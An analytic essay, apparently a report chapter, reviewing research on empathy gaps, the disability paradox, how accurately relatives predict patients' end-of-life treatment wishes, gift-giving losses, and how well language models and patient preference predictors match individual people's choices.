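There is some direct evidence that people imagine themselves in the other person's place. Van Boven and Loewenstein asked students to describe what three hikers lost in Alaska without food were thinking and feeling, and 79% mentioned imagining themselves in the hikers' situation. In a later study, students said they did this even for experiences they could never have, such as when men judged the feelings of a woman whose son nearly died at birth and women judged those of a man with testicular cancer. About half said they had been through something similar, and their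 examples included a bad flu and an unfair grade.

To test for an empathy gap, Van Boven and Loewenstein asked people at a university gym, either just before or just after exercise, whether hunger or thirst would bother lost hikers more. Of those asked before exercise, 57% said thirst, compared with 88% of those asked after. People's answers about themselves differed by the same amount, from 61% to 92%, and statistically explained their answers about the hikers. The experiment doesn't show which group was right, because it didn't include real lost hikers, and thirsty people may exaggerate how bad thirst is. But both groups were judging the same situation, so at least one was wrong.

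An experiment on embarrassment did have a right answer. Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning offered students $5 to dance to Rick James's "Super Freak" in front of a large audience. Other students in the room only imagined that they had received the offer. Only 8% of those who really faced the choice agreed to dance, while 31% of those imagining it thought they would. Students in both groups also predicted whether someone else who faced the real choice would agree:

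| | Would dance themselves | Expected another student to dance |
|---|---|---|
| Students imagining the offer | 31% | 36% |
| Students facing the real offer | 8% | 31% |

Facing the same embarrassing choice as others made students only a little better at predicting how willing others would be. They overestimated others' willingness by 23 percentage points, compared with 28 for students who only imagined the choice. Van Boven and colleagues rightly treat the difference between the two groups' predictions, 31% and 36%, as an empathy gap. The students facing the choice seem to have known how embarrassed they felt and assumed that other people minded less.

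In other experiments, the judges lost money by misjudging others. People usually demand more to sell something they own than they would pay to buy it, partly because losing it hurts. Van Boven and colleagues gave some participants a coffee mug and asked for their lowest selling price, which averaged $5.78. Those without a mug would pay $1.69, and guessed that owners would want $4.18. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.30. Each side realized that the other valued the mug differently, but underestimated the difference by about two fifths.

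The researchers then gave other participants $10 to buy a mug for someone else, and let them keep the change if the owner accepted their single offer. These agents thought owners would want $5.45, but owners wanted $7.38. The agents' offers averaged $6.19, and owners accepted only a quarter of them. The agents earned 93 cents on average, but could have earned $1.50 by always offering $8. Their offers made sense given what they believed about the owners, so better bargaining would not have helped them without a more accurate belief. In a follow-up experiment, agents who received a mug of their own to keep made higher offers and earned more.

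Experiments on pain and exclusion show similar gaps. Nordgren, Banas and MacDonald asked people to judge interrogation methods such as cold, sleep deprivation and solitary confinement. People experiencing a mild version of the same discomfort were more likely to call the method torture. The same researchers studied social pain with a computer game of catch, described in Kellogg Insight's *Downplaying Social Pain* (2011). Some participants received only a tenth of the throws, instead of a third. They then rated being rejected or not being invited to a party as more unpleasant than other participants did, but they didn't rate fear, anger or disappointment any differently.

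In another experiment in the series, people watched someone else being left out of the game. Observers who thought the player was on another team underestimated how much it hurt, but those who thought the player was a teammate did not. The researchers also had middle-school teachers play the game before reading about a boy who bullied a girl. Teachers who had just been left out thought the bullying was more painful for her and wanted the school to give her more support.

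The evidence in *Changing Places* is broad but not very independent, because its own authors ran many of the experiments, often with students. In one of the better outside tests, O'Brien and Ellsworth asked people about a hiker lost without food, water or warm clothes, questioning some indoors and others outside in a Michigan winter. People outside were more likely to say that the cold would bother the hiker, but only if they shared the hiker's politics. Studies of exclusion also conflict. Bass and colleagues reported in 2014 that being left out of the same ball game did not affect people's empathy for someone going through a breakup.

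Having been through the same experience doesn't always help people judge how others feel. New mothers feel more concern for other new mothers than pregnant women do, and think they understand them better, but are no better at guessing their thoughts. Too much experience can even make people less accurate. Campbell and colleagues asked people to copy out a joke either once or five times. Those who copied it five times found it less funny, and expected someone hearing it for the first time to find it less funny too. A nurse who sees severe pain every day might underestimate a new patient's distress in the same way.

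### The disability paradox

Many people with serious disabilities say they have a good quality of life, although most people without disabilities expect such a life to be bad. Researchers call this the disability paradox. It matters because people without disabilities make many decisions that affect disabled people, and because either group could be wrong about how good those lives are.

*Child and Adult Factors Related to Quality of Life* compared autistic adults' ratings of their own lives with ratings by people who knew them, using a World Health Organization questionnaire scored out of 100. The adults gave themselves higher scores on average:

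| Area of life | Own rating | Informants' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | 81.1 | 72.4 |
| Psychological | 72.1 | 63.2 |
| Social | 69.5 | 56.1 |
| Environment | 76.6 | 74.4 |

All of these differences except the one for environment were statistically significant, and they were moderately large, at between 0.6 and 0.7 standard deviations. But only about 22 of the adults could rate themselves, while informants rated about 47. Those who could answer had better cognitive and social skills than the rest, so they may have had better lives. However, informants did not rate these adults' lives reliably higher than the others'. And on the question about overall quality of life, the two averages were almost the same, at 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5.

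One explanation for the paradox is that people adapt and outsiders don't foresee it. A woman who loses her sight has to relearn how to cook, travel and read. After some years she has, and she spends most of her day thinking about her work or her children. When a sighted person closes his eyes to imagine her life, he experiences only the confusion of the first few minutes of blindness. Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven found that people who simulated a disability felt more sympathy for disabled people and liked them more, but thought them less competent. They think such simulations show people what it is like to become disabled but not what it is like to be disabled.

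Even the newly disabled people in Stutzer and Odermatt's survey did not foresee how far they would adapt, so it is not surprising that healthy people don't foresee it either.

The other explanation is that disabled and healthy people use the rating scale differently. When a man with severe arthritis rates his life 7 out of 10, he may be comparing it with the lives of other patients or with his own worst months. A healthy neighbour who predicts a 4 may be comparing his life with her own. They could agree about what his days are like and still choose different numbers. The paradox would then be partly an illusion, and his life might be closer to what his neighbour imagines than his answer suggests.

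Average self-ratings and average informant ratings may not mean the same thing. *Do self-reports and informant-ratings measure the same personality constructs?* tested this for personality with 3,253 people. Of 35 scales, 30 were comparable enough to rank people by either kind of rating, but 28 failed the stricter test that researchers recommend before comparing average scores. If well-being questionnaires have the same problem, the correlation between self-reports and informants' ratings is more trustworthy than the gap between their averages.

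Following the same people over time doesn't settle the question on its own. Suppose a woman predicts just after an accident that her satisfaction in five years will be 4, and five years later she answers 7. She may have adapted more than she expected, or she may now mean something different by 7. Researchers can ask people how they feel at random moments of the day, which makes them less likely to compare their lives with others', although what they mean by "very happy" can also change. Researchers can also ask both groups to rate descriptions of the same lives, which would show whether one group consistently gives higher numbers.

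Another method is to ask how many years of life someone would give up to be rid of the condition. A patient who rates herself about as happy as her neighbours but would still give up several years to walk again might be using the scale differently, or she might want to walk for reasons other than happiness. This is again a gap between what people choose and how they feel, which no rating scale can resolve.

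If patients have adapted, healthy judges are wrong and should defer to patients' reports. If patients use the scale differently, their reports are a poor measure of well-being, and a judge who learns to match them will overestimate how well patients' lives are going. Both explanations could be partly true. Someone who believes in objective goods might add that a person can adapt by giving up on things that would have been good for her, so she is satisfied but still worse off.

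People also adapt to some conditions better than others. Chronic pain is hard to get used to, and outsiders often underestimate it. Kellogg Insight reports that doctors know when their patients are in pain but have trouble understanding how intense it is. If adaptation explains most of the disability paradox, healthy people overestimate how bad a stable disability is and underestimate how bad severe pain is.

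### Noise and bias

These errors can be noise or bias. Noise has no consistent direction, so a judge rates some people too high and others too low. Bias shifts judgments in one direction, as when calm people underestimate others' pain. *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* describes a standard method, the truth and bias model, that measures tracking accuracy and bias separately.

| Error | Usual kind | Direction |
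|---|---|---|
| Careless or changeable answers | Noise | None |
| Missing thoughts that someone gives no sign of | Noise | None |
| Judging pain or exclusion while not feeling it | Bias | Too mild |
| Expecting others to be less embarrassed than oneself | Bias | Too mild |
| Judging a long-standing disability from outside | Bias, if patients have adapted | Too bad |
| Assuming that others feel as one does oneself | Depends on the judges | Towards the judge's own feelings |

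When people project their own feelings onto others, the errors can be random or systematic. If cheerful and gloomy people judge the same stranger, some will rate her well-being too high and others too low, and their errors will partly cancel. But if all the judges are healthy and comfortable, they will err in the same direction.

Asking more judges reduces noise but not a bias that they share. Suppose each judge is too low by b points on average, and the judges' independent noise has a standard deviation of s. For the average of n judges,

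mean squared error = b² + s²/n.

With b = 1 and s = 2, the typical error (the square root of this figure) is about 2.2 points for one judge, 1.02 for a hundred, and still about 1 for a million.

A bias that is the same for every option doesn't change how the options rank, but empathy gaps can change the ranking because they are larger for some conditions than others. Suppose that, once people have adapted, severe chronic pain lowers their well-being by 4 points and losing the use of their legs lowers it by 3, but healthy people estimate the losses at 3 and 5 on average. A health service that surveyed a thousand healthy people would wrongly conclude that preventing paralysis does more good per patient than relieving pain. Surveying a million would make it more confident without correcting the error.

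## How well do people choose on others' behalf?

Relatives who choose a patient's treatment can misjudge what the patient would want, just as a health service can misjudge which condition is worse. Studies of relatives' choices examine something closer to what an optimizer does than studies of well-being ratings do.

These studies use vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary medical situations. In a typical one, the patient imagines that a stroke has left him in a coma and on a breathing machine, and that after a few months his doctor thinks he is unlikely to recover. He says whether he would want doctors to try to revive him if his heart stopped, and a relative separately predicts his answer.

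Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) pooled 16 studies of this kind in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*. The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, who gave 19,526 pairs of answers. Overall, the surrogates were right 68% of the time.

Later reviews found much the same. *Accuracy in Surrogate End‐of‐Life Medical Decision‐Making* (Spalding, 2021) found poor agreement across 25 studies, though the methods were uneven and the results might not apply widely. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) covered studies with at least one scenario about dementia or a similar loss of mental ability. The median accuracy was 71%, and the middle half of the results lay between 64% and 75%. The lowest and highest figures, 33% and 100%, both came from one trial with only 14 pairs. All the surrogates who had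 watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who had heard a description.

### Easy and hard scenarios

Accuracy depends heavily on the situation. Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014), in *Surrogate Decision Making*, tested 64 Swiss families. One randomly chosen member of each family played the patient. She imagined eight states of health and said whether, in each one, she would want treatment for three life-threatening complications. One question was whether she would want antibiotics for pneumonia if an accident had left her in a persistent vegetative state. Her relatives predicted her answers, first alone and then together.

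In the eight scenarios where more than two thirds of patients wanted treatment, the predictions were right about 85% of the time. Accuracy was 70% where more than two thirds refused treatment and 60% where patients were more evenly divided.

The gap between 85% and 70% comes from a bias towards treatment. Frey and colleagues used signal detection analysis, which separates a judge's ability to tell two cases apart from the answer the judge favours when in doubt. A daughter who predicts "treat" every time, for example, shows a strong bias and no ability to tell which patients want treatment. The relatives had some ability to tell, but when unsure, they tended to assume the patient would want treatment. In the evenly divided scenarios, relatives deciding alone did not clearly do better than chance.

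### Chosen surrogates and earlier conversations

Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than those appointed by default, and that talking with the patient about his wishes did not make surrogates more accurate. In the Swiss families, the relatives whom patients chose were right 68% of the time, compared with 70% for those whom Swiss law would have appointed and 67% for a family member picked at random.

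Moorman, Hauser and Carr (2007), in *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses' End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?*, reached the same conclusion with 2,750 married couples, mostly in their sixties, from a long-running survey of people who finished high school in Wisconsin in 1957. Half of the spouses had discussed their wishes with their partners, but those partners predicted the wishes no better than the rest. The partners of seriously ill people had more reason to think about the question, but they predicted no better either.

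The evidence on conversations isn't entirely consistent, however. Clayton and colleagues list a 1998 study of 300 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed end-of-life care in detail with the patient had nearly twice the odds of predicting correctly. This could mean that talking helps, or that pairs who understand each other talk more.

Randomized trials can separate these explanations, because the researchers decide who has the conversation. In *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion*, agreement stayed the same or improved on all 12 questions after the discussion, but the improvement could have been due to chance. *Effectiveness of an Advance Care Planning Intervention in Adults Receiving Dialysis*, a larger trial with 426 pairs, found that structured planning sessions improved agreement on the patient's goals for end-of-life care. Agreeing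 on goals is easier than predicting particular choices. A woman may know from her husband that comfort matters more to him than a longer life, and still not know whether he would want antibiotics for pneumonia.

### Guessing what most people want

How impressive 68% is depends on how often the most common answer would be right. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), Shalowitz and colleagues built a simple rule from opinion polls and published surveys. The rule predicts that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it has at least a 1% chance of leaving him able to reason, remember and communicate, and that he would refuse it otherwise. It uses no information about the individual patient, not even his age.

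The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates in the same scenarios were right in 78.4%. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because the comparison used easier scenarios, such as permanent coma. *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices* (Smucker, Houts and colleagues, 2000) had also found that surrogates chosen by 401 patients aged 65 or over did no better than a model that always predicted the most common answer.

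In Moorman and colleagues' survey, the spouses did worse than that. People said whether they would want to continue all treatment or stop all life-prolonging treatment if they were seriously ill with little chance of survival. One version of the question described severe, constant pain, and the other a limited ability to speak, walk or recognize people. One member of each couple also predicted the other's answers:

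| Scenario | Spouses' actual predictions | If they had given their own answer | If they had always said "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe pain | 74.1% | 70.8% | 79.9% |
| Cognitive impairment | 87.0% | 87.1% | 92.5% |

These people had been married for decades, but they would have been right about their spouses more often if they had always predicted "stop".

People predicted their spouses' choices better than chance. Moorman and colleagues calculate that predictions with the same share of "stop" answers, but no connection to the particular spouse, would have been right 68.8% of the time in the pain scenario, compared with the actual 74.1%. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier to convert percentages into correlations, that improvement implies a correlation of only about 0.3 between a person's estimate and the spouse's real leaning. The 68% accuracy in the review would imply a correlation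 of 0.54 if patients' answers were evenly split.

Information that weak should rarely outweigh a large majority. Suppose that 20% of patients want to continue treatment, so a patient belongs to this group if her leaning towards treatment is more than 0.84 standard deviations above average. Let s be the judge's estimate of her leaning, also in standard deviations from the average, and r its correlation with the truth. The best guess of her leaning is r × s, so the judge should predict "continue" only if

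r × s > 0.84.

With r = 0.3, s must exceed 2.8, which happens in about one case in 400, but the spouses predicted "continue" in about one case in five. They trusted their impressions of each other far too much, at least if the aim was to be right as often as possible.

A surrogate who gives the majority's answer will be wrong about patients who disagree with it. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 195 of 200 patients would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Surrogates predicted 96% of the answers correctly, but they identified only one of the five patients who would have refused. Researchers correct for agreement expected by chance with a statistic called kappa, which divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Kappa was 0.18 for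 the drug question and −0.02 for a question about joining one type of clinical trial.

Like the couples in Epley's study, people tend to overestimate how well they know each other's medical wishes. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 667 Swiss adults aged 50 or over and their partners. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's end-of-life wishes rather well or very well, and these people predicted somewhat better than the others. But the average score on three questions about treatment was 1.9 out of 3. Always giving the most common answer would have scored about 2.2, judging by the preferences people reported for themselves. Some of the shortfall may come from respondents who answered "don't know".

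Results like these have led researchers to propose machine predictors of patients' wishes, but people want more than accuracy from a surrogate. In a separate study, Frey and colleagues asked 668 people to rank six ways of deciding for a patient. They ranked a surrogate the patient had chosen highest and a statistical rule based on similar patients lowest.

Like reports from people who have already tried something, majority preferences are available only for familiar options, such as resuscitation and breathing machines.

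### Projection

When surrogates wrongly predict a patient's wishes, they have often substituted their own, which psychologists call projection. Marks and Arkes (2008), in *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions*, looked only at wrong predictions about seriously ill hospital patients. In 144 pairs, the surrogate was wrong about whether the patient wanted resuscitation, and 62.5% of these errors matched what the surrogate wanted for the patient. In 294 pairs, the surrogate was wrong about whether the patient would rather extend life or relieve pain, and 88.4% of these errors matched the surrogate's wishes. With two options, about half the errors would match by chance if surrogates' wishes were evenly divided, so the second figure is much stronger evidence of projection than the first.

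Moorman and colleagues found projection among healthy couples too. They used the answers to both scenarios to estimate each person's underlying preference. This preference correlated at 0.85 with what people said they wanted for themselves, and at 0.74 with what they said their spouses wanted. People's predictions depended more on their own preferences than on their spouses'.

Moorman and colleagues asked what people would want for themselves, while Marks and Arkes asked what surrogates wanted for the patient. A daughter might refuse a breathing machine for herself but want one for her father because she can't bear to lose him. Projecting this second kind of preference onto the patient could help explain the Swiss families' bias towards treatment.

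Surrogates may project their own wishes onto others even when they try not to. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, people believed that decisions for their partners should follow their partners' wishes, but they could not entirely set aside their own. Some of their inaccuracy may have come from differences in the two partners' willingness to take risks.

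Still, using oneself as a guide is often sensible. In most of the Wisconsin couples, both spouses wanted the same treatment, and in the scenario about cognitive impairment, people would have been just as accurate if they had given their own answer instead of trying to predict their spouse's. Moorman and colleagues cite an experiment outside medicine in which a substantial minority of people would have predicted better by assuming that others were like themselves and ignoring everything else.

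Sharing the decision could cancel out some of the errors that projection causes. In Frey and colleagues' study, families who discussed the patient's wishes and decided together were right about those wishes 71% of the time, and a majority vote of their separate predictions was right 72% of the time. Neither figure was reliably better than the 68% to 70% for single surrogates. If three relatives are each right 67% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, a majority vote should be right about 75% of the time. The families had three surrogates on average, so their smaller gain would make sense if relatives tend to make the same mistakes.

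The tied votes show one such mistake. About 17% of votes ended in a tie, and the researchers counted ties as refusals because they expected relatives to overestimate how often patients want treatment. When they counted ties as requests for treatment instead, accuracy fell from about 71% to 64%, below that of a single relative picked at random. Voting did not remove the shared bias, so the higher accuracy depended on the researchers knowing its direction in advance.

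### Patients who change their minds

Even a surrogate who knew a patient perfectly would sometimes seem wrong, because patients don't always give the same answer twice. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of them, more than half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. These changes were often associated with changes in health, mood or understanding of the illness. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional time researchers asked.

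Those figures overstate how often people's answers change from one time to the next, because they count anyone who changed at any point, and where a study reported several rates of change, the review used the highest. Some wishes are also steadier than others. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, a study of frail older people, at least 80% gave stable answers about how much comfort, independence and three other goals mattered to them, but only 61% did so about extending life, the goal most directly relevant to the choices in surrogate studies.

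*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites an earlier review by Auriemma, Nguyen and Bronheim, in which most patients kept their preferences but about 30% changed them. If so, a wife who remembered exactly what her husband had once said would match his new answer only about 70% of the time. That is barely better than the 68% that surrogates actually score, so it might seem that they are already about as accurate as anyone could be. (The same paper also describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance, which Frey and colleagues' results contradict.)

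But 70% is the limit for someone who relies on an old answer. In vignette studies, patients and surrogates usually answer at about the same time, so a change of mind over several months doesn't count against the surrogate. What limits the score is wavering, where a patient with a settled leaning sometimes gives the other answer. Suppose that all the changes are wavering, and that each answer matches the patient's settled leaning with probability p, independently of the other answers. Then

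chance that two answers agree = p² + (1 − p)².

For this to equal 0.70, p must be about 0.82, so a surrogate who knew the patient's settled leaning would be right about 82% of the time. If some of the changes are real, as when illness alters what a patient wants, a surrogate who kept up with them could do better. So patients' inconsistency explains part of the gap between 68% and 100%, but relatives could probably still improve.

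Because preferences do change, a daughter could correctly predict all of her mother's answers in a vignette study and still choose wrongly for her later. A husband who knows only what his wife wanted a month before giving birth could make the same mistake.

### Gifts and tastes

People also choose for one another when they buy presents, with lower stakes and far more options. For *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas* (1993), the economist Joel Waldfogel asked Yale students to estimate how much their holiday gifts had cost and the most they would have paid for them, leaving aside sentimental value. In his first survey, the students thought that their gifts had cost $438 on average but would have paid only $313. Using two surveys, he estimated that gift-giving destroys between a tenth and a third of the value of gifts. Friends and partners chose better than grandparents, aunts and uncles did.

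Waldfogel's method measures how much value is lost when people choose badly, which percentages of correct predictions don't. But his estimate has several weaknesses. The students had to guess the prices, and the estimate left out sentimental value, which may be much of the point of a gift. Asking people what they would pay for something also tends to produce low figures, as in Van Boven's experiment with mugs. When Sara Solnick and David Hemenway ran a similar survey in 1996, recipients on average valued their gifts at more than they had cost.

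Waldfogel later made a fairer comparison by asking people to value both gifts and things they had bought for themselves. Per dollar spent, people got 10% to 18% more value from their own purchases than from gifts. Givers therefore seem to choose somewhat less well than recipients would, but not disastrously, perhaps because they mostly choose from the ordinary things shops sell.

Knowing someone for longer doesn't necessarily make it easier to predict what they'll like. In *Older but Not Wiser* (2011), Benjamin Scheibehenne, Jutta Mata and Peter Todd asked people in couples to predict how their partners would rate 118 items, including meals, films and kitchen designs. Young couples, together for about two years on average, predicted 42% of the ratings correctly. Older couples, together for about 41 years, predicted 37%, although they were more confident. Long-term partners may pay less attention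 to each other's tastes because they think they already know them, or may not notice that those tastes have changed. The study compared different couples at one time, so it can't show that any couple's predictions got worse.

### Human accuracy by task

The table lists these results alongside those for judging feelings. The scores are on different scales, so a higher number in one row than in another doesn't mean better judgment.

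| Task | Judge | Yardstick | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating someone's well-being | People who know them | Self-ratings | r = 0.42 |
| Guessing a thought during a conversation | Close friends | What the person wrote down | About 30% of possible points (strangers: 20%) |
| Predicting treatment choices | Relatives and chosen surrogates | Patients' answers to vignettes | 68% |
| Predicting treatment choices in easier scenarios | Relatives and chosen surrogates | Patients' answers to vignettes | 78.4% (rule based on polls: 78.5%) |
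| Predicting choices about treatment in severe pain | Husbands and wives | Spouses' answers | 74% (always "stop": 80%) |
| Predicting tastes in food, films and kitchens | Partners of about 2 years; of about 41 years | Partners' ratings | 42%; 37% |
| Choosing gifts | Family and friends | Recipients' valuations, without sentimental value | About 67–90% of the cost |

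## Are AI systems already as accurate as people?

An AI system doesn't need to judge very well to match people at these tasks. Relatives predict patients' treatment choices correctly about 68% of the time, and in several studies a rule that ignored the individual patient did at least as well. Large language models are trained on enormous amounts of human writing, which contains plenty of evidence about what most people want. It is less clear whether they can predict what a particular person wants.

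### Choosing between lives

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) compared people's choices between life stories with those of GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's leading model. The study used 28 short stories, each covering someone's work, family, friendships, income and death. The researchers paired the stories and randomly varied details such as income and age at death. In spring 2025, about 2,900 US adults read some of these pairs and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. A March 2026 version of GPT-5.4 then chose from the same pairs, with instructions to answer as an adult living in the US. The researchers had not yet published the human results, so the model could not have learned them in training.

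Two people who saw the same pair of lives agreed on their choice 61% of the time (a correlation of 0.22). A person and GPT-5.4 agreed 66% of the time when the model answered immediately (0.33) and 68% when it reasoned first (0.36). People chose the two lives in a pair about equally often, so the correlation is the share of cases in which two sets of choices agree minus the share in which they disagree.

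So GPT-5.4 predicts which life a stranger will choose more accurately than you could by looking at what another stranger chose for herself. The study didn't ask partners or friends to make predictions, so it doesn't show that the model would predict better than they would.

The model could have an advantage just because it answers more consistently. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time, a correlation of 0.49. GPT-5.4's repeated answers correlated at 0.83 without reasoning and 0.88 with it. Abdel Haq and colleagues therefore estimated how much careless answers, real differences between people, and the model's mistakes each contributed to the disagreement.

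They started with carelessness. Suppose that people answer at random on some share of occasions, ν, and otherwise choose the life they really prefer. A person's two answers are then linked only when neither is random, so

correlation between a person's two answers = (1 − ν)².

Setting this equal to 0.49 gives ν = 0.30, so people behaved as if they answered at random 30% of the time. The same calculation gives 9% for GPT-5.4 without reasoning and 6% with it.

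People also agree with each other less (0.22) than they agree with themselves (0.49), and carelessness can't explain that gap. The researchers assumed that the share of people who truly prefer one life follows a standard type of distribution across pairs. On that assumption, the gap implies that in an average pair, about 80% of people prefer one life and 20% prefer the other.

The last step was to work out how well the model's choices would match people's if it always knew which life the majority preferred:

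expected correlation = (1 − ν for people) × (1 − ν for the model) × (the majority's average lead).

For GPT-5.4 without reasoning, this is 0.70 × 0.91 × 0.59, or about 0.38. The real correlation was 0.33, which is 86% of that. With reasoning, the figure is 92%. The researchers therefore estimate that the model correctly infers the majority's preference in 86% to 92% of pairs. The formula treats the remaining pairs as coin flips, half of which should match the majority's choice by chance, so GPT-5.4 would favour the majority's choice in about 93% to 96% of pairs. These estimates are imprecise, and the 86% could plausibly be as low as 63% or as high as 100%.

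GPT-5.4's choices were a less reliable guide to how people trade one good thing against another. Without reasoning, the model valued a longer life, measured in income, 44% more than people did and cared 32% less about avoiding hardship at work, though either difference could be due to chance. With reasoning, it predicted people's choices better but valued a longer life 126% more than they did, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model pick out the most striking features of a story, while trade-offs depend more on intuition. A system that used these values to plan people's lives would give up too much income for extra years, even if it was good at predicting which of two described lives they would choose.

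### Adding facts about the person

The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 more information about each person whose choice it was predicting. They started with the person's age, gender, marital status and number of children. They then added the person's answers to eight questions about attitudes, such as how important a long life was to them and whether they would accept fewer luxuries in exchange for one. The table gives the correlation between people's choices and the model's predictions.

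| What GPT-5.4 knew about the person | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Adult living in the US | 0.326 | 0.356 |
| Also age, gender, marital status and children | 0.330 | 0.360 |
| Also eight attitudes | 0.356 | 0.331 |

These facts barely helped, although they bore directly on the choices and people answered the attitude questions fairly consistently. They changed many of GPT-5.4's answers without bringing them much closer to the person's. With all the facts and no reasoning, its choices correlated at only 0.65 with its earlier choices, well below the 0.83 expected from repeating the question. The facts may have helped so little because most of the writing that models learn from reveals little about the writer, which makes it hard for them to learn what kind of person wants what.

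Abdel Haq and colleagues write that whether language models can reveal the preferences of specific individuals "lies beyond what we can establish". They also tested six earlier or smaller OpenAI models, but those tests could not settle this either, because all six models answered the same question about a typical American. The best of the six, o3, matched GPT-5.4's correlation of 0.36.

Other researchers have given models far more information about each person to create digital twins, which are models set up to answer as one particular individual. In the best-known study, Park and colleagues interviewed people at length, gave each transcript to a language model, and asked the model to answer surveys as that person. Earp and colleagues put the model's accuracy at about 85%, close to how reliably people repeat their own answers after two weeks. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful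 or Unnecessary*, puts it at 84%.

Both descriptions make the twins sound more accurate than they were. Park and colleagues' 85% is the ratio of how well the twins matched people's survey answers to how well people matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers, for example, a twin with that score gets 68% right. That is still a good result, because no one can be expected to predict answers that people themselves change. But many survey questions have one very common answer, so a twin can score high partly by giving that answer.

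### Predicting treatment choices

Medical ethicists have proposed using AI to help relatives decide for patients who can't. The original idea, the patient preference predictor, relies on surveys that link people's treatment wishes to characteristics such as age and sex. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* gives the example of a young woman in a coma. If most young women of a similar background say they would not want continued tube feeding in that condition, the prediction is that she probably wouldn't either.

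Georg Starke and colleagues built a working version in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another added information likely to be in medical records, and a third added personal values and preferences. They repeatedly trained the models on four fifths of the people and tested them on the rest. All three models were more accurate than people's partners, and the best was right 70.6% of the time.

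The partners set a low standard. The Code & Cure podcast episode *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones* reports that they were right about 58% of the time and that many of them answered "I don't know". *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life* reports that 58.6% of a closely related sample of 1,430 older Swiss adults wanted resuscitation, so always predicting "yes" would have been about as accurate as the partners. The best model beat that rule by about 12 percentage points, so it had learned something about how people differ. But the podcast also reports that demographic facts such as age and sex were the strongest predictors, ahead of people's values.

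In the same sample of older adults, 92.2% would refuse life-prolonging treatment if they faced a high risk of permanent mental incapacity. Even 90% accuracy on that question would be unimpressive, because always guessing refusal would score higher.

Language models can also try to learn a patient's preferences from that patient's earlier choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4, released in 2023. They showed it 28 choices a patient had made between cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, health side effects and cost, then asked it to predict that patient's next 20 choices. It predicted about 70% of them correctly. In a further experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% after five example choices to 64% after ten, then levelled off.

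In a second study, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), the same team asked GPT-4 which of two donor kidneys a patient would accept. It was right 75.5% of the time after seeing one of the patient's earlier choices and 80.0% after seeing five. Its average stated confidence, about 76% and 79%, was close to its accuracy, whereas couples tend to be overconfident in their predictions.

GPT-4 was barely more accurate than chance after five examples in the cancer study, but did well after only one in the kidney study. This suggests the kidney choices were easier to predict, perhaps because most patients want much the same thing from a kidney. Four more examples, the only additional information about the individual, raised accuracy there by less than five points.

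Cheng and colleagues simulated all the patients in both studies, using statistics from real patients' answers. Each simulated patient weighs survival against cost by a formula, with some randomness added. A real patient may also care about something the formula leaves out, such as living to see his daughter's wedding, or may change his mind when he gets worse.

A team in Singapore is testing its predictor with real people. The system asks each person to work through imagined medical situations and learns how they weigh things like longevity, comfort, independence and the burden on others. It then suggests choices in new situations and shows which values led to each suggestion. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports that participants agreed with an early prototype 86.7% of the time. This would be well above the usual figure for relatives, but NUS Medicine doesn't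 give the number of participants or say how often guessing the most common answer would have been right. The figure could also be inflated if participants saw the system's suggestions before making their own choices, since it is easier to accept a reasonable suggestion than to arrive at it independently.

By late 2025, none of these systems was in clinical use, and accuracy may not be the reason. *Patient preference predictors revisited* argues that the problem is their design, which reduces a patient's wishes to a few general preferences and ignores how decisions depend on the setting, the timing and the people involved. After a severe brain injury, for instance, a family may have to decide again every few days as the outlook changes.

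### Unnecessary or unhelpful?

Some critics object that a survey-based predictor treats a patient as a member of a group and not as someone with his own reasons. In response, Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, which would fine-tune (further train) a language model on the patient's own emails, messages, posts and records so that it would answer as he would have.

Marchegiani argues that such a system is always either unnecessary or unhelpful. Suppose a man once wrote to his sister that he would never want to live on a breathing machine. His family would learn more from reading that message than from a prediction, because they could see when he wrote it, whether he was joking, and what prompted it. Fine-tuning loses most of that context. Now suppose he never wrote anything relevant. The model will still produce an answer, perhaps even in his style, but the answer will be based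 on what people in general want or on accidental patterns. For example, if people who order Chinese food happen to refuse life support more often, the model might predict from his takeaway orders that he would refuse it too. His family couldn't tell that the answer had nothing to do with his values.

Marchegiani proposes that AI instead search the patient's records and show the family his own words for and against a treatment, with dates and sources. The family and doctors would then decide what those words mean.

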